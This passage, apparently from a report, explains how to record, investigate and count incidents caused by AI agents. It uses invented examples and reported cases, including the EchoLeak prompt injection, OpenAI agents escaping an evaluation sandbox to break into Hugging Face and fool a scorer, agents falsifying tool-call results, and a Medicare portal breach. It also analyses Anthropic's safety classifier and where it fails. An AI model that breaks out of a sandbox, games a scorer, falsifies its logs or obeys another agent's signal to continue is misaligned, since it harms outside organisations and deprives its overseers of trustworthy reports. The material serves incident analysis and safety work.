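Activity logs record every input and output of the model and of each part of the scaffolding. These include the prompts, the files and web pages the agent read, its commands and their results, and its reasoning trace, which is the text many models write as they work towards an action. System documentation covers the exact model version, its settings and a history of changes. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the model itself. Tool information covers what each tool let the agent do, how the agent got access to it, and its state before and after the incident.

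The record needs a history of changes because a model can change while its name stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became overly flattering. OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator who knew only the name "GPT-4o" could not have reached that conclusion.

Ezell and colleagues match each kind of evidence to the causes it can reveal. They list tool information and the user's prompt as evidence of contextual factors only, and reasoning traces and the agent's actions as evidence of all three groups of causes. Their category for the prompt seems too narrow, since nobody can tell whether an agent misunderstood a request without reading it.

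The EchoLeak case study shows how much an investigator can miss without logs. In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

Public information shows that an attacker could place malicious text in an inbox that Copilot read, and that Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered out the text nor stopped the data from leaving. The model's error is still unknown. It may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request, an error of understanding, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway, an error of decision. Marking outside text more clearly might prevent the first error but not the second. Without the logs, the reasoning traces and the details of the fix, outsiders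 also can't judge how much risk remains.

### What a regulator's form leaves out

Sidhu and colleagues offer a template for reports that companies send to an outside body. It covers the dates, the models involved, how people were using them, how much autonomy the models had, who was harmed and what may have contributed to the incident. Three of its features are worth copying. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. They describe what the system did separately from why it did it. Each follow-up has the same ID as the first report, so readers can see how the account changed.

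The template could help an authority choose which incidents to investigate and compare them across companies. To prevent a recurrence, an engineering team needs details that the template's initial and follow-up reports don't request: the exact instruction, the permissions and credentials in force, the approvals, the individual tool calls and the name of the person responsible for each repair. The template asks for the date the incident was detected but not how it was detected.

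The European Commission's form also asks for only one end date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the form doesn't define "end date", so it could mean the end of the fault or the end of the harm. They define it as the date the systems return to normal functioning. A team should record both the end of the fault and the end of the harm, because an engineer can stop an agent long before customers get their data back.

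### A full record

The record below is for the version of the invoice deletion in which the agent had read the address. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Version 2; actual impact corrected from Sev2 to Sev3 after the customer count |
| Involvement | Action: an agent deleted live invoice records |
| Actual impact | Sev3: 1,200 of 40,000 customers (3%) could not see their invoices for 35 minutes; no permanent loss |
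| Potential impact | Sev1, weak barrier: the only backup had failed on 3 of the last 30 nights |
| Conduct | C3: the instruction was limited to staging, and the agent had read "production" in the address |
| Exact instruction | "Delete the test invoices in staging that are more than 30 days old." |
| Permissions and credentials | Shared database credential no. 17, which could delete records in staging and production |
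| Approvals | None requested; the scaffolding treated the session as staging, where deletions needed no approval |
| Versions | Supplier's full model identifier; scaffold 4.2; system prompt revision 31 |
| Tool calls | 10:01:12, read the connection settings, including the address; 10:02:05, ran the deletion |
| Detection | Automatic alert for missing invoices at 10:09 |
| Response decisions | 10:12, the on-call engineer revoked the credential before grading the incident |
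| Barriers | Worked: alert, backup. Missing: separate production credential, confirmation before deletion |
| Recovery | Backup restored at 10:30; 14 newer records retyped by 10:37 |
| Causes | Shared credential (certain); no confirmation step (probable); agent continued after reading the address (certain, but the type of error is unknown) |
| Responsibility | Owner of the credential; owner of the agent's settings |
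| Corrective actions | Separate the credentials: database lead, today. Keep seven backups and test one weekly: platform lead, Friday. Require approval for deletions: agent tools lead, two weeks |
| Evidence | Agent transcript, database log and alert history; access limited to the reviewers |

The team should copy the agent's instructions into the record word for word. A summary such as "asked the agent to clear out old invoices" could make an unauthorised deletion look authorised. The team should also save the agent's permissions before anyone changes them, since an engineer may narrow the credential within minutes and leave no trace of what it allowed at the time of the incident.

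If a person approved an action, the record should include what the approval screen showed. Alexey Grigorev, for example, thought a command would remove only duplicates, and a field containing only "approved" would hide that kind of misunderstanding.

Each grade needs a reason beside it so a colleague can challenge or correct it later. Each corrective action needs one owner and a date. Responders can fill in the times, the instruction and the credential on the first day and leave the causes for the review. A minor incident with no serious potential impact and a C0 for conduct needs only a few of these fields.

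### The Hugging Face reports

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping the isolated environment of a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident left a large public record. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July and later added dated updates to the top of the page, so readers can see what changed and when. Two reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI's runs to 37 pages, and a joint report by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, runs to 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

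OpenAI's technical report covers everything from the agents' first unexpected activity in the spring to the company's response and planned repairs. The joint report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covers only those subjects, and almost all its data comes from 7 to 13 July. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the planned repairs.

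OpenAI did not pay for the joint report, but it set the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. One gap they note concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. According to The Decoder, METR had called for investigations to ask whether training had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The agreed scope excluded both questions.

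The reports differ most on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the evaluation, and OpenAI's technical report still says they were trying to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But the agents believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it.

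OpenAI's summary of the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the search for solutions a primary driver but also says that most of the agents already had the correct answer. Both explanations could be true if the agents first went to Hugging Face for solutions and later wanted information about the scorer. For the attack itself, Wijk and colleagues' explanation is better supported, since agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. The agents were also wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version didn't check how they had found the answer.

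Which fix will work depends on the agent's motive. Protecting the answers better would do little to stop agents that aim to fool a scorer. Training agents to stop when a task is impossible, as OpenAI now plans to do, would address both motives.

The two reports also give different figures for impossible tasks. OpenAI counts 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever answered correctly. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluation's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scorer accepted correct answers obtained by cheating.

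A conduct grade depends on details such as the instructions the agent received. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt, but Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions, which told agents to use one specific weakness in the target program and warned that any other approach would fail.

Only OpenAI describes the missed warnings, which are the focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after its agents knocked out an internal service, then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. It didn't link its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed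 it.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But its report doesn't explain the advice of 27 June. The people on call may have had a sensible reason, or they may not have known about the earlier sighting. A field for response decisions would record what they knew at the time, which a blameless review needs.

The incident also shows why a record must name the scaffold as well as the model. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt. OpenAI reports only their combined effect, so the figure doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

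Even a complete transcript may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the recorded results of some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A team should therefore keep its logs where the agent can't change them and compare the transcript with the logs of the systems the agent used. In the invoice case, the database's log should show the same deletion at the same second. That comparison requires exact times. The OpenAI transcripts lacked them for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

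The choice of transcripts also affected the findings. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added a set of 1,196 from agents that had used the shared message board, whether or not they joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their report during the investigation, partly because of the new data. If a team reads only some of its transcripts, it should record how it chose them.

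### The agent's own account

An agent's explanation after an incident, like the PocketOS "confession", is weak evidence because the model has no separate memory of how it arrived at the command. It writes a new answer from the transcript, much as an outsider would, and a leading question can influence that answer.

Suppose the agent in the invoice case replies that it thought the address was a staging address. The team can keep the reply as a lead, labelled as the agent's statement, and should check any factual claims in it, such as a list of other records the agent says it changed.

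A reasoning trace is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the model wrote it before acting. Ezell and colleagues cite a study of an OpenAI agent whose trace revealed a plan to cheat on a coding task by skipping the tests. But a trace may leave out what led to an action, or give a reason that had no effect on it. The same study found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour, so a trace with no sign of misconduct doesn't prove there was none.

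A trace alone may not show why an agent acted. In one trace from the Hugging Face incident, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent described the message as authorisation and continued. The trace can't rule out that the agent would have resumed without the message, though the obvious explanation, and OpenAI's, is that the message changed its course.

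Using another model to read the traces adds another source of error. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A team can use a model to find the relevant passages, but a person should read the ones that decide a grade.

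### Rerunning the incident

Running the task again can test an explanation, but it may not reproduce the incident. Most models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can act differently from the same starting point. Conditions may also have changed, for example because engineers have repaired the database or the supplier has updated the model. Sometimes the model is no longer available. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model from the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

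A few uneventful reruns prove little. An agent that makes a particular mistake in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of avoiding it throughout ten reruns.

Reruns are more useful for comparing conditions. In the invoice case, the team could build a sealed copy of both databases and run the task many times, half with "production" in the address and half with a neutral name. If the agent deleted the records equally often in both conditions, the word probably had no effect. If it deleted them less often when it saw the word, it can sometimes detect the danger, and the team could look for what was different in the runs where it went ahead. For this test, the record has to include the model's settings and a description of the environment, and the team has to save a copy of the environment before repairing it.

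### Retention, privacy and secrets

Logs may be deleted before anyone knows an incident has happened. As of May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If an agent enters the wrong prices in a shop and nobody notices for six weeks, a log kept for 30 days will be gone.

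Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a fixed period and extending that period if an investigation begins. They suggest longer periods for agents whose mistakes could be more serious, such as those that make purchases or help with financial decisions. A company that uses a supplier's agent should keep its own copies of the logs for longer than it has ever taken to discover an incident. Once it opens an incident record, it should suspend automatic deletion of the related logs.

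Keeping transcripts for a long time is risky because they can contain customers' details, employees' messages and passwords. Sidhu and colleagues advise companies to collect only what they need, replace names with codes and control who can read the logs. They acknowledge that these measures can remove details an investigator needs, and that people may still be identifiable from coded data. One compromise is to let all engineers read the short record but only reviewers open the full transcript, and to log who opens it.

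The record should never contain readable passwords or keys, even in the restricted copy. The logging software can replace each one with a label, such as "credential no. 17", so reviewers still know which one the agent used. If a key has already reached the log, the team should revoke it, since anyone who could read the log could have copied it.

The filter that removes secrets needs testing too. Database addresses sometimes include a password, so an engineer might configure the filter to hide the whole address. In the invoice case, that would also have removed the word "production", and the team could not have told whether the agent's conduct was C0 or C3.

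## What can the counts in a log prove?

Suppose the company from the invoice case reviews its log. In March its agents completed 10,000 runs and the team recorded 20 incidents. In September they completed 40,000 runs and the team recorded 40. Incidents per 1,000 runs fell from 2 to 1, but a manager who looked only at the total, which doubled, might conclude that the agents are getting worse.

The fall in the recorded rate may not be real either. Suppose engineers watched the agents less closely as they got used to them, and so went from recording half of all incidents to recording a quarter. The recorded rate would then halve even if the actual rate stayed the same. All the numbers are invented.

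| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Incidents in the log | 20 | 40 |
| Logged incidents per 1,000 runs | 2 | 1 |
| Share of incidents noticed and recorded | 50% | 25% |
| Incidents that happened | 40 | 160 |
| Incidents that happened per 1,000 runs | 4 | 4 |

The count in a log is the product of exposure (how much the agents ran), the rate of incidents per unit of exposure, and the share of incidents that somebody noticed and recorded. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, find that counts in public databases of AI incidents combine the same three factors. They propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, then classifying the change.

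| Category | Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat |

If the evidence is too weak to establish either trend, the result is "unclassifiable". The category names can mislead. The company's corrected figures would count as "mitigating" in this grid because the rate is flat and use is growing, yet four times as many incidents happened in September as in March. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a category does not indicate the total amount of harm.

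In their main example, they estimate that people in the United States had about 4 million chatbot conversations seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. Harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the rate fell from 60% to 33%. After allowing for uncertainty, they give "mitigating" a weight of 59% and "escalating" 10%, with the rest unclassifiable.

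The example illustrates the method well, but it is weak evidence about chatbots. Each harm estimate is the exposure multiplied by a share of bad responses, which Mengesha and colleagues derived from figures OpenAI published about its own models. The fall in the rate therefore depends entirely on those figures. OpenAI also measured the responses on "challenging" conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones.

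Counting database entries would have been a worse way to measure harm. A search of the AI Incident Database matched 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations they covered rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries that each summarised harm to many people account for nearly all of the increase.

### Choosing what to divide by

Mengesha and colleagues recommend writing down the question before counting anything. Their template has four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event counts as harm, and what period the count covers. For the invented company, the question might be "Of the runs in which an agent could change live records, how many per month changed a record nobody had asked the agent to change?"

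Exposure should include only runs in which the harm was possible, because a team can otherwise improve its figures by giving agents more harmless work. Suppose agents could change live records in 5,000 of the March runs and only 8,000 of the September runs, because most of the new work was reading and summarising. If every logged incident happened in a run with that access, the logged rate for those runs rose from 4 to 5 per 1,000, even though the rate across all runs halved.

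Runs also vary in length. If a typical run grows from 20 tool calls to 200, the agent has ten times as many chances to do something wrong, and the incident rate per run will rise even if each call is as safe as before. A team that has counts of both runs and tool calls can report incidents per run and per call.

### Incidents that nobody notices

Microsoft's incident records provide some evidence on how well automatic monitoring works. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on hundreds of thousands of incidents that Microsoft's engineers handled between June 2020 and February 2024. It compares incidents that occurred in services such as Azure OpenAI, or had a word such as "GPT" in their title, with an equal number from other cloud services.

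People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, compared with 13.7% for the other services. The AI services' monitors also had a higher false-alarm rate, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to immaturity. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Some failures are also hard for a monitor to detect. In a smaller sample of severe incidents, 14.5% involved a model that returned a bad answer without an error, or a content filter that malfunctioned.

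The 38.3% is the share of recorded incidents that people caught and monitors didn't. Incidents that neither caught aren't in the records, so the share that Microsoft missed can't be calculated from them. The study also covers failures of cloud services, mostly from before agents were common, so the figure can't be applied to agents. Incidents rose nearly tenfold after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to millions of new users, but they had no measure of use from which to calculate an incident rate, so the records don't show whether the services became less reliable.

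An incident in 2026 shows how long an AI agent's break-in can stay hidden. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It told the Australian government on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the break-in. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The government's own systems had missed the intrusion, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

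Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations only because it searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the incidents dated back to April and that the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed them.

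Six weeks after that count, on 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. The July search had left out the set of test sessions that contained it.

A log is always least complete for recent months, because people discover some incidents only later. A report on June written on 1 July would have left out the Medicare incident, and a chart comparing June with the previous January would have made June look better than it was. Each record therefore needs two dates, one for when the incident happened and one for when somebody discovered it. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists Anthropic's three incidents under 30 July, the day they were disclosed, so a monthly chart of those entries would wrongly show a cluster in July.

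It is also unclear what should count as one incident. Anthropic's three incidents took place in six runs, because four of the runs attacked the same organisation and were counted together. Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat repeated failures as an open problem. A team can keep both numbers, using the six runs to estimate how often a run goes wrong and the three incidents to plan repairs.

If a team has two separate ways of finding incidents, it can estimate how many it misses. Suppose a monitor finds 40 incidents in a month, people report 20, and 10 are on both lists. The monitor found half of the incidents that people reported. If it finds half of all incidents, there were about 80, and the team has found 50 of them. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same obvious cases, which is likely. For the same reason, OpenAI's monitor could flag everything employees reported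 and still miss many other incidents.

### Reasons not to record an incident

People leave some incidents out of a log because they fear the consequences of recording them. An engineer may expect a long review. A team may fear losing permissions that make its agent useful, especially if managers decide permissions by counting incidents. A company may worry about publicity, which is one possible reason someone deleted the reference to AI from Amazon's note. According to CNA, OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it.

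Relabelling is harder to spot, because the event stays on file under another name. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI did offer a briefing and explain that a model had used the flaw to read internal files, so the email wasn't a cover-up. But a vulnerability is a weakness that someone might exploit, and here a break-in had already happened. Staff saw the email the next day and began by checking whether the vulnerability was real. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office didn't hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

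Relabelling the causes of incidents can change a count in the same way. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its prompt had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. By September, its investigation had found two recurring problems in the models' conduct: they discounted evidence that they were on the live internet, and they were willing to take potentially harmful actions to finish a task. The July post had already described some of this behaviour, including a model that continued after recognising that its target was real. Still, a log that counted only "model failures" could have gone from zero to several without any new incident.

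One sign of pressure on grades is a cluster of incidents just below a threshold. If the illustrative Sev2 begins at 5% of customers, and the log has nine incidents that affected between 4% and 5% but only one that affected between 5% and 6%, somebody should check how people arrived at those percentages.

Blameless review reduces the fear of punishment. It does much less about a team's wish to keep its agent's permissions or a company's wish to avoid bad press, and nothing about incidents no one has seen. When it works, people report events they used to keep quiet, so a rise in recorded incidents in the first months of a new reporting policy is poor evidence that the agents have changed. Public counts have a similar weakness. The AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions, which is a good way to find cases but makes the count depend partly on volunteers'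 enthusiasm.

Automatic capture of every tool call doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, and it measures exposure with no extra effort. But a list of commands doesn't show which ones the user had authorised, and it misses harm done through advice. Searching the captured data finds only what the search covers, as Anthropic's missed sessions showed. More sensitive alarms catch more incidents but also go off falsely more often, and engineers who get too many alarms stop reading them carefully.

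### What zero incidents can prove

A log with no serious incidents may mean that the agents are safe, that nobody looked, or that the agents haven't run long enough to cause one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) explicitly allows for the second possibility in its scale of incident phases. It calls the first phase "No Evidenced Occurrence", meaning that there is no evidence of incidents, though some may have occurred.

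The third possibility is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose each run has the same chance *p* of a serious incident, and the runs are independent, so that what happens in one has no bearing on another. The chance that *n* runs in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. An agent that causes a serious incident in 1% of its runs would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 300 runs without one. The true rate could be far lower than 1%, but 300 runs are too few to show that.

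If there have been incidents, the 3 becomes a larger number.

| Serious incidents | 95% upper bound | Bound for 600 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 1.0% |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 1.3% |

One incident in 600 runs is an observed rate of 0.17%, but the true rate could be almost five times that, based on a one-sided 95% upper bound. Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end is somewhat higher, so a team should use the same kind of bound every time.

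Such bounds can still allow many serious incidents when agents run often. At 40,000 runs a month, a rate of 1% would mean 400 serious incidents. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 runs without a serious incident.

The same rule applies when checking the log itself. If a reviewer reads 200 randomly chosen transcripts from September and finds no incident that the team missed, the share of runs with a missed incident could still be as high as 1.5%, or 600 of 40,000 runs. Reading 200 transcripts is worth doing because it would probably expose a very common failure, but it can't establish that the log is complete.

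Small counts also make it hard to detect a change in the incident rate. Suppose there are two serious incidents in one month and four in the next, with the same exposure. Even if the underlying rate hadn't changed, four or more of the six incidents would fall in the second month about a third of the time.

### Why the true bound is usually higher

Runs are seldom independent. Suppose a team's 300 clean runs consist of 10 tasks, each repeated 30 times. If the agent always handles a given task the same way, the team has only 10 independent tests, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%.

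Most cases fall in between. A common rough correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 30 runs per task and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so 300 runs count as about 77 independent runs and the bound rises to 3.9%.

Anthropic's incidents show where such a correlation can come from. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website's domain. Every run of that exercise contained this flaw, and in four of them Claude attacked the real company. It would be a mistake to apply the table to three incidents in 141,006 runs and report a rate below one in 18,000, because the runs came from many different exercises and the danger was concentrated in those with a particular set of faults. For an agent in one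 of those exercises, the rate may have been much higher. The search had also missed an incident.

A bound applies only to the agent that produced the runs. If the supplier updates the model, or the team rewrites the system prompt or adds a tool, the earlier runs become evidence about a similar agent. The formula doesn't measure how similar the two agents are, so the team has to judge that. OpenAI found that a different scaffold and system prompt could cut one kind of misconduct more than a hundredfold. This suggests that changes that look small can have large effects, and there is no reason to expect them always to help.

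Changes of task have the same effect. Three hundred clean runs of correcting spelling on web pages are little evidence that an agent can safely move a customer database, even with the same model and credential. The work can also change gradually without anyone deciding to change it, as engineers come to trust an agent and give it harder jobs.

Repairing an agent changes which runs should be counted. Suppose an agent causes a serious incident on its 300th run and then completes 300 clean ones. If nothing changed after the incident, the record is one incident in 600 runs, with an upper bound of 0.8% on the incident rate. If the team fixed the cause, only the 300 runs after the fix are evidence about the new set-up, so the record is zero incidents in 300 runs, with an upper bound of 1%. The bound is higher because fewer runs count, even though the repaired agent is probably safer.

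### What near misses add

Near misses are more frequent than disasters, so they can be used to estimate the rate of disasters when none have occurred. Suppose the invented company's agents have completed 3,000 runs with access to live records and never permanently lost any data. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of permanent loss. The log also contains 12 wrong deletions that the team reversed from a backup, which is 0.4% of runs, and the backup failed on 3 of the last 30 nights. If wrong deletions and backup failures are independent, a permanent loss should happen in about 0.4% × 10% of runs, or one in 2,500.

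Unlike a count of zero, the estimate shows how the company could reduce its expected losses. Halving the backup's failure rate would halve them. But that rate is the weaker part of the estimate, because three failures in 30 nights are compatible with a true rate of up to about 24%, which would more than double the expected losses. The estimate also assumes that the backup is no more likely to fail when an agent deletes something. That was false at PocketOS, where multiplying the two rates would have badly understated the danger.

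Adding near misses and severe incidents into one total can mislead, because the total may fall while the danger grows.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Badly formatted reports | 90 | 30 |
| Wrong deletions, reversed from a backup | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The total has halved, but the number of events that could end in a permanent loss has doubled. It makes sense to count events together only if they could lead to the same harm in the same way. A badly formatted report therefore doesn't belong in the same count as a wrong deletion. A wrong deletion that a backup reversed does belong with one that it didn't, because the difference is whether the backup worked, and the team can measure separately how often backups work.

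Near-miss counts also depend more on people's willingness to report than counts of severe incidents do, because a near miss gives customers nothing to complain about. If reported near misses triple after a team makes reporting easier, while severe incidents and exposure stay level, the most likely explanation is better reporting. A sudden drop in near misses is at least as suspect as a rise, especially just after managers start using the count to judge the team.

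## How do log entries become tests and safeguards?

The invented company used its 12 reversed deletions to estimate how often it would lose data permanently. The team can also make such a loss less likely by using the same entries to write a test for the agent or build a barrier that stops the next wrong command. Anthropic and OpenAI have described doing this after agents misbehaved inside their own companies.

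### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by agents. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article it published in March 2026, describes three entries. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from the remote copy of a code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness.

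The company drew on such cases when it built Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts. A second model, called the classifier, reviews the riskier actions before they run. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- **Overeager behaviour:** The agent oversteps while trying to help, for example by using a credential it happened to find.
- **Honest mistakes:** It misjudges the blast radius, perhaps by taking a shared database for a test one.
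- **Prompt injection:** Someone has planted instructions in a file or web page, and they divert the agent from its task.
- **Misalignment:** The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic said in March that it did not see this in practice.

Anthropic tuned the classifier to the first two reasons, because it had real examples of them. But the classifier doesn't have to decide which of the four reasons applies, since it blocks the action in every case. This is useful because an agent's reasons are hard to establish.

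The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions, and Anthropic sorts them into four groups. The table pairs five examples adapted from the log with the group that seems to fit each best.

| What the agent did | Why auto mode would block it | Closest group of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to "clean up old branches", it issued a delete for remote ones | The request was vague and the deletion irreversible | Destroying data or sending it outside |
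| After a login error, it searched files and settings for other tokens | The tokens might be meant for another task | Crossing trust boundaries |
| Asked to "cancel my job", it picked the job with the closest name | The job might belong to someone else | Bypassing review or affecting others |
| It tried to share a script through a public website | The user might consider the script confidential | Destroying data or sending it outside |
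| A check blocked a release, so it retried with the check turned off | The release could affect shared systems | Bypassing review or affecting others |

The remaining group covers actions that make a system harder to monitor or defend, such as turning off its logs. Each rule covers more than any one incident. For example, the rule against changing jobs the agent didn't create applies however the agent chose the job. Broad rules also block harmless work, so Anthropic added exceptions, such as one for installing software that the project already lists.

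The classifier treats anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, whereas OpenAI found that its own agents interpreted their authorisation permissively. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system involves the user again.

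### Approval fatigue

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of these prompts and attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless and should be approved anyway.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline, but careless testers may also have got through more prompts.

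The comparison probably makes auto mode look better than it is. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and clearly dangerous commands should be the easiest for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, an approval step that stops only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands is a weak safeguard, and a team should hesitate to list "the user must approve" as its main corrective action.

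### How good is the classifier?

Anthropic's March article reports three tests. The ranges in the last column are rough 95% intervals calculated from the sample sizes.

| Test set | Sample | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of benign calls | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to steal data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

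The middle row is the most relevant to a team worried about its own agents, but it is also the least certain. A classifier with a true miss rate of 30% would do at least this well on 52 overeager actions about 3% of the time. The set is small because each case required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to catch it.

That requirement causes a second problem, which the range doesn't account for. All 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An employee who also believed she had asked for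 the result might not report it, so the missing cases could be the ones the classifier gets wrong most often.

Suppose people notice half of all overeager actions, and the classifier misses 17% of those and 45% of the rest. Its true miss rate would be 31%, just above the top of the range. The half and the 45% are invented to show that a biased sample can matter as much as a small one. Anthropic also used the overeager cases to tune the classifier and choose its inputs, which could make the 17% figure too low.

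*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose ambiguous tasks on purpose. But they also found a gap that matters on ordinary tasks. Auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. So an agent can sometimes edit a file to do what the classifier would have blocked as a command.

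### Rules for particular commands

In June 2026 Anthropic added narrower rules to auto mode. Claude Code now blocks several commands that discard uncommitted work unless the user asked to discard it. It also blocks commands, including Terraform's, that delete a whole cloud set-up unless the user asked to delete that specific one.

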